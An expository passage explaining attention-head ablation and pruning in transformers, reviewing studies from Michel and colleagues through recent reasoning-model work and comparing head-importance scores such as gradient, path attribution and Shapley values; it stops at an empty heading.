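# Redundancy and pruning of attention heads in transformers

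## What an attention head is and what it means to remove one

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models use this design. The network keeps a vector of numbers for each token and updates those vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward block processes each position separately. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the models in the first pruning studies had between eight and sixteen heads per layer.

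Two 2019 studies found that trained models keep most of their performance after losing many heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched heads off in models that had finished training, while Voita, Talbot and colleagues, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, continued training their models as they removed heads. Neither result shows why the models could lose those heads. A head may be removable because it contributed nothing, because it duplicated another head, because other components compensated for its loss, or because the test didn't require what it did.

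### How a head computes its output

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, in which each attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it can read. These dot products are scores, and a higher score means a better match. The head divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each query or key vector, because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores slow down learning.

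The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses the weights to average the values, and an output matrix Wₒ converts the average back to the full width of the model:

Attₕ(x) = Wₒ · (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ), where αᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √dₖ)

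Here q is the query at the position the head is updating, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value at position i, and the subscript h identifies the head. Every head has its own matrices.

Vaswani and colleagues joined the averages of all heads end to end and multiplied the result by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this equals a plain sum: cut the large matrix into one block per head, let each head use its own block, and add up the results. With a gate gₕ in front of each head, the output of the layer is

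MHAtt(x) = Σₕ gₕ · Attₕ(x)

Every gate is 1 in the intact model, and setting a head's gate to 0 removes that head. The attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, so removing one drops its term and leaves the outputs of the layer's other heads unchanged.

Removing a head changes the input to later layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at each position, and later components read only that sum. If two heads add the same vector, their contributions can't be told apart in the sum. But Elhage and colleagues point out that a head works in a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts and never interact.

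### Width and share of the parameters

Designers usually divide the width of the model among the heads in each layer, so each head is narrow. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has width 512 and eight heads per layer, which leaves 64 dimensions for each head. Together, the eight heads require about as much computation as one head of full width. Dividing the width should let the layer attend to several positions at once for different purposes, where a single head would have to blend them into one average.

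An encoder layer of that model has four attention matrices of 512 by 512, about 1.05 million weights, and two feed-forward matrices of 512 by 2,048, about 2.1 million. Attention therefore has a third of the layer's weights, and one head has an eighth of that third. Michel and colleagues report that attention also has roughly a third of all parameters in the two larger models they pruned, and that one head has 6.25% of its attention layer's parameters in the first model and about 8.3% in the second. The second model has 144 heads, so one head has around 0.2% of the network's parameters, and a small loss after removing it is not very surprising.

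### The models in the experiments

The early experiments used translation transformers, which have two halves. An encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time. They contain three kinds of attention:

- in encoder self-attention, source positions read one another;
- in decoder self-attention, each position of the translation reads itself and the positions before it;
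- in cross-attention, the decoder reads the encoded source sentence.

The translation model of Michel and colleagues has six layers and sixteen heads per layer for each kind, which makes 288 heads in all.

The second model was BERT, an encoder-only network from 2018. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden words, and users fine-tune it for a task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The version in these experiments has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

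Decoder-only language models predict the next token of a text. In these models, a head reads from the current and earlier positions and writes to the current one, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, is the usual subject of detailed circuit studies.

### Ablation and the choice of a replacement value

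Ablation replaces a head's output while the model runs to see what changes. Researchers mostly choose among three replacements. Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros, which is equivalent to multiplying the head's output by a gate value of zero. Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over a reference set of texts. Resampling ablation inserts the head's output on another text. Single draws are noisy, so the experimenter repeats this with many texts and averages the effects.

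*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates the methods by splitting a head's output into two parts:

Attₕ(x) = μₕ + δₕ(x)

A head's output consists of its average and whatever varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resampling keeps the average but replaces the variation with that from another text.

The average matters because later layers were trained with it present. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call zero an arbitrary value because later components may rely on a head's average as a fixed offset. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an extreme case, which it credits to the researcher Neel Nanda. Suppose a head adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. This output carries no information about the text, but zeroing it shifts the input of every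 later layer away from the values seen in training, and the model may fail badly. Mean ablation would leave the 100 in place and show no loss.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) tried to measure how much of the damage comes from inserting a value that misleads the later layers, rather than from deleting information the model needed. Their method replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm, which keeps the misleading effect as small as a constant can make it. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences that it must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, counting both attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling. None of these replacements carries any information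 about the original sentence, so Li and Janson attribute the entire excess to misleading values. On that task, a large loss under zero ablation was therefore poor evidence that a component mattered. A small loss is more reliable evidence that it doesn't matter, because the best constant can never do worse than zero.

The choice between replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with an average does not always change the conclusion. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with averages, a difference well within the spread between runs. Ablating five random heads reduced performance by about 6%.

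Mean ablation also has problems. The average keeps any information that all the reference texts share. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead. The average can also be a value that the head never produces. For example, a head that outputs +1 half the time and −1 the other half has an average of 0.

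The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, which presents a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour, argues for resampling for such reasons and adds a hypothetical case in which zeroing hides a component's importance. A model trained with dropout, the random switching-off of components, normally uses modules M1 and M2. When M2 outputs zero, a third module, M3, takes over and does the work almost as well, so zeroing M2 makes it look irrelevant. Resampling gives M2 a normal-looking but wrong output, so M3 does not take over and performance drops. The appendix concedes that the example is artificial, but it shows that zero ablation can understate a component's importance as well as overstate it.

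### Pruning, with and without retraining

Pruning removes heads permanently. Setting a head's gate to zero produces the same output as deleting its matrices, but only deletion saves memory and time. Whether the remaining weights change afterwards matters more for interpretation than which method is used.

Without retraining, the remaining heads stay as they were, and a good score shows that the trained model can do the test without the deleted heads. With retraining, the remaining heads can learn what the deleted ones used to do. A good final score then shows that a smaller network is enough for the task, but it is little evidence of whether the original network was using the deleted heads. To limit this problem, Voita and colleagues froze the decoder while they pruned encoder heads and retrained the encoder, so that the lost functions could not move to the decoder. The remaining encoder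 heads could still change.

### Four reasons why a head can be prunable

Michel and colleagues call a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if the model performs comparably without it. This fairly describes the measurement, and at least four different situations can produce that result.

A head may be idle, adding almost nothing to the residual stream on most inputs. An experimenter can check this without removing the head, by measuring the size of its output. A head that adds the same large vector on every input is not idle in this sense, and later layers may depend on that vector.

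Or the head may be duplicated, meaning that other heads make the same contribution at the same time and the model has more of it than necessary. The head and its duplicates are all active in the intact model.

Compensation can look like redundancy because in both cases the model's output may change little when a head is removed. But compensation happens only after the removal, so the head was contributing until then. Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which take over part of another head's work when that head is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers offset the loss of a whole attention layer in the same forward pass.

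Finally, a head may seem unnecessary because the test doesn't include the kind of text it helps with. A head that matches closing brackets to opening ones can be pruned on any test without brackets, however much the model depends on it elsewhere. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that results from replacing activations hold only for the kind of prompt used in the experiment. Pruning results are likewise limited to the kind of text in the benchmark.

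### A worked example with two heads

Suppose heads A and B each add 0.5 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 1.0, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is at least 0.4. Removing either head leaves 0.5, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both leaves 0, and the model answers incorrectly. An experimenter who removes one head at a time will therefore call both unimportant, even though the model needs at least one of them.

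The table sets this case beside three others, one for each of the remaining reasons.

| Situation | A and B when intact | Intact total | Without A | Without B | Without both | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B is a backup for A | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both idle, a third head adds 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
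| The test does not need them | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, removing either head alone passes the test. Removing both heads reveals the duplicated pair and the backup pair but does not distinguish between them. To do that, the experimenter has to look at B in the intact model, where it adds 0.5 if it is a duplicate and nothing if it is a backup. The case in the last row shows up only on a different test.

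It would also help to record the total, and not just whether the answer was right. The total falls from 1.0 to 0.5 when one of the duplicated heads is removed, but accuracy does not show this drop. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the metric, the replacement value and the reference data among the choices that change the outcome of such experiments and that researchers often leave implicit.

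Heimersheim and Nanda treat a pair like A and B as an OR gate, in which either input is enough, and suggest restoring heads instead of removing them. The test starts from a run in which both heads carry the wrong values, then restores one at a time. Restoring A alone brings the total to 0.5 and recovers the correct answer, and so does restoring B, so the test detects both heads. It misses them if the answer needs both heads together, because restoring only one has no effect, even though removing either one would break the answer.

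Testing heads jointly soon requires a lot of computation. BERT's 144 heads allow 144 single removals but 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a function that three heads share. Michel and colleagues considered a search over combinations impractical, so they ranked the heads by estimated importance instead.

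## Removing heads from trained models without retraining

The most direct way to find out whether a trained model needs a head is to switch the head off, leave all other weights unchanged, and run the test again. Michel and colleagues did this with the 288-head translation model and with BERT, replacing each removed head's output with zeros. The translation model turns English into French and, with all its heads, scores 36.05 BLEU on a set of news articles. BERT was tested on MultiNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and judges how the second relates to the first.

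### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, one at a time, and most removals barely changed the BLEU score. The worst removal lowered it by 0.53 and the best raised it by 0.24. Only eight of the 96 changes were statistically significant at the 1% level, and four of those were improvements. At that level, 96 tests would produce about one false positive by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real, but they are small.

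It isn't very surprising that removing a head can help. Training lowers the whole network's average loss on the training text, but this doesn't guarantee that every head is useful on one particular set of news articles.

The effects of removing heads one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing many at once. When Michel and colleagues kept only a fifth of the encoder's self-attention heads, the BLEU score fell to around 30. Yet the changes from removing each of the 96 heads alone add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, so removing all of them would improve the translations if the effects were additive.

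### One head left in a layer

The second experiment removed all but one head from a single layer and left the other layers intact. Michel and colleagues tried keeping each head in turn and reported the best result. The translation model's BLEU score changed as follows.

| Kind of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
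| Cross-attention | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

Most layers could run on one head out of sixteen. The last cross-attention layer could not, and a few others showed smaller losses when reduced to one head. In BERT, no layer showed a statistically significant loss with one head out of twelve, but nine of the twelve layers scored lower. The largest drop was 0.96 percentage points, which may be real but too small for the test to confirm.

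Using the same data to choose which head to keep and to score the model inflates the result. Michel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, choosing the head on one dataset and scoring the model on another. BERT still had no significant loss in any layer. In the translation model, half of the 18 attention layers now showed a significant change, and the loss in the last cross-attention layer grew to 18.89 BLEU.

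### Removing heads across the whole model

To prune heads across the whole network, Michel and colleagues ranked all heads by an importance score, which estimates how strongly the loss responds to a change in each head's gate. They then removed the lowest-ranked heads, 10% of the total at a time. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and about 40% of BERT's, roughly 58 heads in each model, before performance visibly suffered. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

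The 40% figure depends on the task, MultiNLI, as well as on BERT itself. When Michel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for other tasks, it tolerated the loss of up to 60% of its heads in sentiment classification, and up to 50% in judging grammaticality or recognizing paraphrases.

These results seem to conflict with the one-head-per-layer experiment. Leaving one head in every layer of BERT would mean removing 132 of 144 heads, or 92%. If the effects simply added up, BERT would lose only 3.3 points of accuracy, the sum of the twelve changes measured one layer at a time, but it actually loses far more. Part of the gap may be due to the choice of heads, since the layer experiment found each surviving head by trial and the whole-model experiment relied on an estimated ranking. But Michel and colleagues also warned that the effects of removing heads from different layers were likely to compound,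 which can happen in at least two ways.

One is that several layers can supply the same information. Suppose BERT needs to detect that a sentence contains a "not", and heads in layers 3, 5 and 7 can each do so. Stripping the heads from any one of those layers is harmless because the other two still supply the information, but stripping all three removes it. This is the same redundancy as in the duplicated pair from the previous section, spread over several layers.

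Removing many heads can also make a network fail when those heads share no information. Each removal changes the residual stream a little, so later layers read vectors unlike those they saw in training. A network may tolerate one such shift but fail when fifty accumulate, even if none of the removed heads carried anything important. Cumulative pruning cannot distinguish this explanation from shared information, because in both cases performance would stay flat and then fall steeply.

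### Why cross-attention tolerates less

Michel and colleagues also pruned each type of attention in the translation model separately. The model still had a BLEU score of around 30 after they removed 80% of the heads from either encoder self-attention or decoder self-attention, but performance collapsed when they removed more than 60% of the cross-attention heads.

A plausible reason is that the decoder can access the source sentence only through cross-attention. Without it, the decoder can only continue its own text, whereas after an encoder head is removed, the source words still pass through the encoder's residual stream and reach the decoder in a less processed form.

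This doesn't fully explain the loss of 13.56 BLEU in the last cross-attention layer, because the five earlier cross-attention layers kept all 80 of their heads in that test. Either the last layer fetches something that the earlier ones do not, or the zeros themselves did some of the damage, since they replaced fifteen head outputs close to the point where the model chooses a word. Li and Janson's later work on replacement values, described in the previous section, gives reason to suspect that the zeros caused some of the loss, but the BLEU score doesn't show how much.

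### Other texts, and the gain in speed

A head that looks unimportant on news articles might matter for other text. Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head removals with the translation model on Reddit comments and with BERT on a MultiNLI test set drawn from different sources. In both models, the effects on the old and new test sets correlated above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. A correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one set account for a quarter of the variation in effects on the other, though noise in so many tiny effects would lower the figure in any case. Michel and colleagues' conclusion that the most important heads are "universally" important is too strong, since both test sets in each pair pose the same task.

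Pruning also made BERT faster, mainly when it processed many examples at once. With half of the heads deleted, Michel and colleagues measured a speedup of 17.5% for batches of 16 or 64 examples, but less than 3% for batches of one or four. On MultiNLI, BERT could lose only 40% of its heads without visible harm, so deleting half to get the full speedup lowers accuracy somewhat on that task.

### Single heads in mathematical reasoning models

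Recent language models that write out long solutions tolerate less pruning than BERT did. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed heads from four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, starting with the heads whose removal hurt the written reasoning least. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed near its original level at first, then fell steeply, reaching half that level after only 12% to 15% of the heads were removed. The pruned models mostly still produced answers in the right format, so accuracy fell because they became worse at solving the problems.

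Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, returned to removing one head at a time. They zeroed heads in a few layers of four language models and tested each variant on MATH500, which *When2Think* (2026) describes as a uniform sample of 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics. They report that performance collapsed in some variants and improved surprisingly in others.

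In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialized in mathematics, removing head 3 of the first layer cut algebra accuracy from 91% to 6%. The head in the same position was also critical in two larger Qwen models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing either head 3 or head 25 of the first layer left algebra accuracy at 2%. Nguyen and colleagues did not investigate why. They set the heads' outputs to zero, which removes both any information that only those heads supply and any constant offset that every later layer relies on, so either loss could explain the drop. Replacing the outputs with their averages would help distinguish these explanations.

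The gains are another matter. The largest one that Nguyen and colleagues highlight also comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model: without head 0 of layer 15, accuracy in the category "Counting & Probability" rose from 63% to 79%. The reported scores in that category are all multiples of 1/38, so it contains 38 problems, and the gain amounts to 30 correct answers in place of 24. The standard error of a score of 63% on 38 problems is

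√(0.63 × 0.37 / 38) ≈ 0.078

or about 8 percentage points. The gain of 16 points is twice that.

Both versions of the model answered the same problems, so a more sensitive test counts only the answers that changed. A net gain of six correct answers requires at least six changes. If exactly six answers changed, and each was equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance that all six improved is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. If ten changed, a net gain of six means that eight improved and two got worse, and the chance of at least eight improvements is 5.5%.

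A gain of 16 points would be fairly good evidence if the head had been chosen in advance, but it is unremarkable as the best of so many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested 48 heads in this model and compared the results in seven subjects, which makes 336 comparisons. If each removal changed six to ten answers in this category, chance alone would produce one to three gains of this size among the 48 heads.

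The category's other results support the same conclusion. Outside the first layer, 26 of 36 removals raised the score and only four lowered it. The intact model's 24 correct answers may have been slightly low by chance, since the 36 pruned variants averaged about 25. This is more plausible than most heads in three widely separated layers interfering with counting and probability.

Gains in one subject also tend to shrink on the full benchmark. Removing head 7 of layer 21 raised geometry accuracy from 49% to 61% but lowered precalculus from 66% to 59%. Across all subjects, the number of problems solved rose from about 370 to about 377 out of 500. This is a gain of 1.4 percentage points, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

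Nguyen and colleagues also report consistently positive gains across models and subjects. However, they measure each gain as the best pruned score minus the intact score, and the best of a dozen or more noisy scores will nearly always beat a single one, even if pruning has no effect.

Nguyen and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained a selector on 1,500 problems to predict which head to remove for a given question, then tested it on new problems. It did better than both removing random heads and sampling answers from the intact model with some randomness. They did not compare it with the intact model's single most likely answer, so the experiment does not show whether removing a head works better than leaving the model intact.

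Removing heads can still improve a model's predictions. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a few selected heads in a 15-billion-parameter model produced up to 271 more correct predictions on one task. Removing many more heads made the models fail completely. The paper suggests that several circuits compete for the output, so deleting a poor one helps until the last useful one is gone.

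### Pruning the upper layers and rescaling what remains

Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, removed attention from whole layers near the top of a model. In Llama-3.1-8B they pruned the top eight of 32 layers, a quarter of all heads. They deleted only the query and key matrices, which determine where each head reads, and kept the value and output matrices. Each position then passes its own value through the output matrix, without mixing in anything from other positions. A scale factor s controls how much of the result enters the residual stream:

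new x = x + s · Wₒv

Here x is the vector at one position, v is that position's own value, and Wₒv stands for the sum over all heads in the layer.

The factor compensates for how the removal changes the size of the layer's output. An intact head adds a weighted average of many values, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71. Without averaging, the layer may add much larger vectors than later layers received in training. Liu and Liu left the weights unchanged and tried values of s from 0 to 1 for each pruned layer, working from the top down. They kept the value that gave the lowest perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles.

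The choice of s made an enormous difference, as the scores in percent show.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing among given answers (six tests) | Writing an answer (five tests) | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65.6 | 43.1 | 49.7 |
| Pruned, s = 1 | 60.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Pruned, s chosen per layer | 64.0 | 31.1 | 36.2 |

On the writing tests, pruning with s = 1 lowered scores by 39.7 points, and choosing a better scale recovered 27.7 points, or 70% of the loss. Because both versions removed the same heads, at least 70% of the damage came from what the pruned layers added to the residual stream, rather than from losing information that only the deleted attention could supply. The remaining 12 points are harder to interpret, because even the best scale may leave some of the misleading effect in place.

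Liu and Liu describe the factor as a way to restore the vectors to their normal size, but the values they found suggest that it mostly suppresses the substitute output. From the top layer down, the values were 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0. In seven of the eight layers, the best value was 0.2 or less, and with s = 0 the attention layer adds nothing, which is ordinary zero ablation. Zeros were a bad replacement value in some experiments in the previous section, but here they were close to the best one available. The chosen scales did not improve every result. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 75.0%.

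How much accuracy a pruned model keeps also depends on the kind of test. With s = 1, the model kept most of its accuracy when it chose among given answers and almost none when it had to write one. Liu and Liu's explanation is that picking one of a few options is easier than predicting each token from the whole vocabulary. They use answer length to explain why, with the chosen scales, the model kept 87% of its original accuracy on short trivia questions but only 73% on GSM8K. Each token in a written answer builds on the tokens before it, so errors have more chances to accumulate in a long solution. If a pruned model made a fatal mistake on 1% of tokens, it would get through a 16-token answer 85% of the time and a 256-token solution less than 8% of the time. Liu and Liu give roughly these lengths for trivia answers and GSM8K solutions. This may be one reason Mishra's reasoning models failed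 so much earlier than BERT, which only had to pick a label.

The choice of layers also matters. When Liu and Liu pruned the bottom eight layers instead of the top eight, the average on the tests with given answers was 32.7% instead of 60.4%. They argue that in high layers the vectors at different positions become so similar that attention weights approach a plain average, which leaves the heads little to select. But both versions used s = 1, and a misleading output from an early layer passes through more of the network than one from a late layer, so the comparison doesn't establish that the lower heads carry more information.

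Pruning speeds up the model more on longer texts, because the computation in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. The pruned model took 4.5 seconds instead of 5.4 to process 65,536 tokens, which is 16.7% less time. At 1,024 tokens, it took about 4% less.

### What a removal can establish

Removing a head without retraining measures how much the trained network depends on that head when all the other heads are present. Because the other weights stay fixed, a large drop in performance means that the network depended on the head's output, even if only on the part that is the same for every input.

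A small loss from removing a head does not show which of the four reasons made it prunable. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) illustrates one reason with heads that attend only to the marker at the start of a text and add almost nothing to the residual stream, so removing them does little harm. The paper calls these heads dormant rather than redundant because their weights are still in place, and resetting and briefly training those weights gives the model capacity it never had before.

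The design also can't show whether a model with fewer heads could have learned the task from the start. BERT was trained with twelve heads in every layer, and the fact that it fails when half of them are removed shows only that these particular weights depend on the missing heads.

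## Scores that estimate a head's importance

Removing heads one at a time, as in the previous section, gives each head a direct score. If L is the average loss on a set of test examples and gₕ is the head's gate, this score is

Dₕ = L(gₕ = 0) − L(gₕ = 1)

with every other gate left at 1. A positive score means that the head was helping, and a negative score means that the model does better without it.

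The drawback is that this requires one run through the test per head, which is manageable for BERT but not for much larger models. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, a language model with 4,608 heads, on 14 tasks with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt. Scoring every head directly would have taken 4,608 × 14 × 3 evaluations, or nearly 194,000. They scored the model's 64 feed-forward blocks directly and used an estimate for the heads.

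### The gradient score

The estimate starts from the slope of the loss as a head's gate moves slightly away from 1. If the loss were a straight line in the gate, that slope would give the whole cost of moving the gate to 0:

L(0) ≈ L(1) − dL/dgₕ, so Dₕ ≈ −dL/dgₕ, with the slope taken at gₕ = 1

This is a first-order Taylor estimate, meaning that it uses the slope and ignores any curvature. Michel and colleagues took the size of the slope on each example and averaged it:

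Iₕ = E|dL(x)/dgₕ| = E|Attₕ(x) · dL(x)/dAttₕ(x)|

Here E is the average over examples x. The second form follows from the chain rule, because the gate multiplies the head's output Attₕ(x). The factor dL(x)/dAttₕ(x) measures how the loss responds to a small change in that output. Backpropagation, which computes gradients in training, produces this factor for every layer in a single backward pass, so scoring every head in the model takes one forward and one backward pass over the examples.

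A head's gradient score is zero if its output is zero or points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. The score therefore can't distinguish an idle head from an active one that isn't needed for the test.

### What the absolute value does

Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value of each example's slope before averaging, because otherwise large positive and negative slopes cancel out. In a well-trained model, they should cancel almost completely. Scaling a head's gate has the same effect as scaling its output matrix, and once training has converged, no small change to the weights lowers the average training loss. The average slope for each gate is then close to zero on the training data, however important the head is.

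The gradient score has no sign, so a head that raises the loss can score as high as one that lowers it. Held and Yang (2022) objected to the score for this reason in *Shapley Head Pruning*. They wanted to find harmful heads, but an unsigned score can only identify heads to which the loss is sensitive.

### When the slope gives the wrong order

Suppose the loss depends on one head's gate g as L(g) = (1 − g)². At g = 1 the slope is 0, but removing the head (g = 0) raises the loss from 0 to 1. For another head, L(g) = 0.1(1 − g), so the slope has size 0.1 and removing the head raises the loss by 0.1. The gradient score ranks the second head above the first, although removing the first raises the loss ten times as much.

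Every head's slope tends to be small on an example where the model is very confident. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, the loss is nearly flat, but removing one head might still cut that probability to 50%.

### Comparing heads in different layers

Gradients can be larger in some layers than others for reasons unrelated to the heads' usefulness. Michel and colleagues therefore divided each score by the ℓ2 norm of its layer's scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. An alternative is the ℓ1 norm, which for these scores is their sum.

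The method of normalizing scores within each layer can change which heads are pruned first. If one layer has raw scores of 7, 3, 0 and 0, and another has four scores of 5, dividing each score by its layer's sum turns the 3 into 0.30 and each 5 into 0.25. The head that scored 3 then ranks above every head in the second layer. Dividing by the layer's ℓ2 norm instead gives 0.39 and 0.50, so that head ranks below them.

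*Why Can You Lay Off Heads?* (Chiang and Chen, 2021) compared normalizing by each norm with not normalizing in RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT with 384 heads. When the same share of heads was pruned, the model performed best with the ℓ1 norm. Chiang and Chen conclude that this norm better reflects heads' importance, but the evidence only shows that it gives a better pruning order. Normalizing by either norm also treats layers as about equally important, so a layer that contributed almost nothing would still have heads with high normalized scores.

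### Attribution along a path of gate values

The slope at g = 1 describes only the start of the path from g = 1 to g = 0. Attribution along a path instead measures the slopes at several gate values and averages them. For (1 − g)², the slopes at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have sizes 1.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Their average is 1, which is exactly how much (1 − g)² increases when the head is removed by lowering g from 1 to 0.

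Averaging the slopes is unnecessary for a single head, since removing the head gives the same number in one run. Moving all the gates together from 0 to 1 saves computation, because each step yields a slope for every head. The heads' average slopes add up to the difference in loss between a model with no heads and the intact one. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) used attribution scores to identify the most important heads and derived a pruning method from the scores.

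Moving the gates together also helps with duplicated heads. Suppose L = (1 − gₐ)(1 − g_b), so the loss rises to 1 only if both heads are removed. Removing either one alone leaves the loss at 0, and both slopes in the intact model are 0. But when both gates have the same value t, each slope has size 1 − t. This averages to 0.5 as t goes from 0 to 1, so the method attributes half of the loss increase to each head. The method assumes that a model with all its heads at, for example, 30% strength is informative about one that always runs them at full strength.

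### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The players here are heads, and the winnings are the accuracy that they add to a model without any. Imagine adding the heads in a random order and noting how much the accuracy changes when head h joins. The Shapley value φₕ is the average of that change over all orders:

φₕ = average of [V(S with h) − V(S)]

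S is the set of heads already present, and V(S) is the model's accuracy with those heads minus its accuracy with none. For the duplicated pair, whichever head is added first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average.

| Loss | Gradient size at the intact model | Cost of removing the head | Average slope along the path | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − g)² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1(1 − g) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
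| (1 − gₐ)(1 − g_b), for either head | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A head and its backup would also get half the credit each if the model passes the test with either head present but fails when both are removed. Shapley values depend only on how the model scores with different sets of heads, so they can't show which of the two was working in the intact model.

An exact calculation for 144 heads would need 2¹⁴⁴ evaluations, about 2 × 10⁴³. Held and Yang sampled random orders instead. They stopped following an order when fewer than half of the heads remained, so their estimates describe models that still have most of their heads. This is arguably an improvement, since a network with few heads left passes its later layers vectors unlike any from training. They also stopped sampling a head once its value was very probably positive. Even with these shortcuts, the calculation took about 100 times as much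 computation as the gradient score and several days on one graphics processor.

They applied the method to XLM-R, a multilingual model they had fine-tuned only on English examples. For each language, they removed the heads with negative values without retraining. Accuracy on a multilingual version of the MultiNLI task rose by an average of 1.6 points over 15 languages. Removing the same number of heads in order of the gradient score raised it by about 0.4 points, and random removal lowered it in nearly every language.

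The largest gain was in labelling Chinese words with their parts of speech, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised accuracy, to 55.3% on average, so about 40% of the gain came from having fewer heads, regardless of which were removed. Held and Yang nonetheless credit their choice of heads and describe random pruning as useless or harmful.

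### Relevance propagation and confidence

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up one of the model's predictions, where the scores so far divide up its loss or accuracy. Voita and colleagues started from the score that their translation model gave its top-ranked next token and worked backwards through the network. At each step, a unit passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

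R(u) = Σ_z [W(u,z) · u / Σ_u′ W(u′,z) · u′] · R(z)

Here u is a unit's value, z runs over the units it feeds, W(u,z) is the connecting weight, and u′ runs over the inputs of z. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive relevance 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is the method's conservation principle. A head's relevance is the sum over its units, divided by the total for its layer and averaged over the tokens that the model generates.

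The method needs no gradients, but it ignores the network's nonlinear functions. The shares can also become very large when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2 sum to 1, so a relevance of 8 is split into 24 and −16. A head can be highly relevant to a wrong translation, because the method doesn't compare the prediction with the correct answer.

Confidence is simpler and uses only the attention weights. For each token, Voita and colleagues took the largest weight the head assigned to any position, excluding the end-of-sentence symbol, and averaged these weights over a set of sentences. A head that usually puts most of its weight on one token gets a high score. Using this score to estimate importance assumes that sharp attention is useful, which need not be true. If the score counted attention to the marker at the start of a text, the dormant heads from the previous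 section would rank at the top.

The two scores agreed reasonably well in the translation encoders. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence and would have ranked near the bottom of the layer by that score. This head tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence. In the model trained on film subtitles, it gave its largest weight to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon one.

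### A score derived from theory

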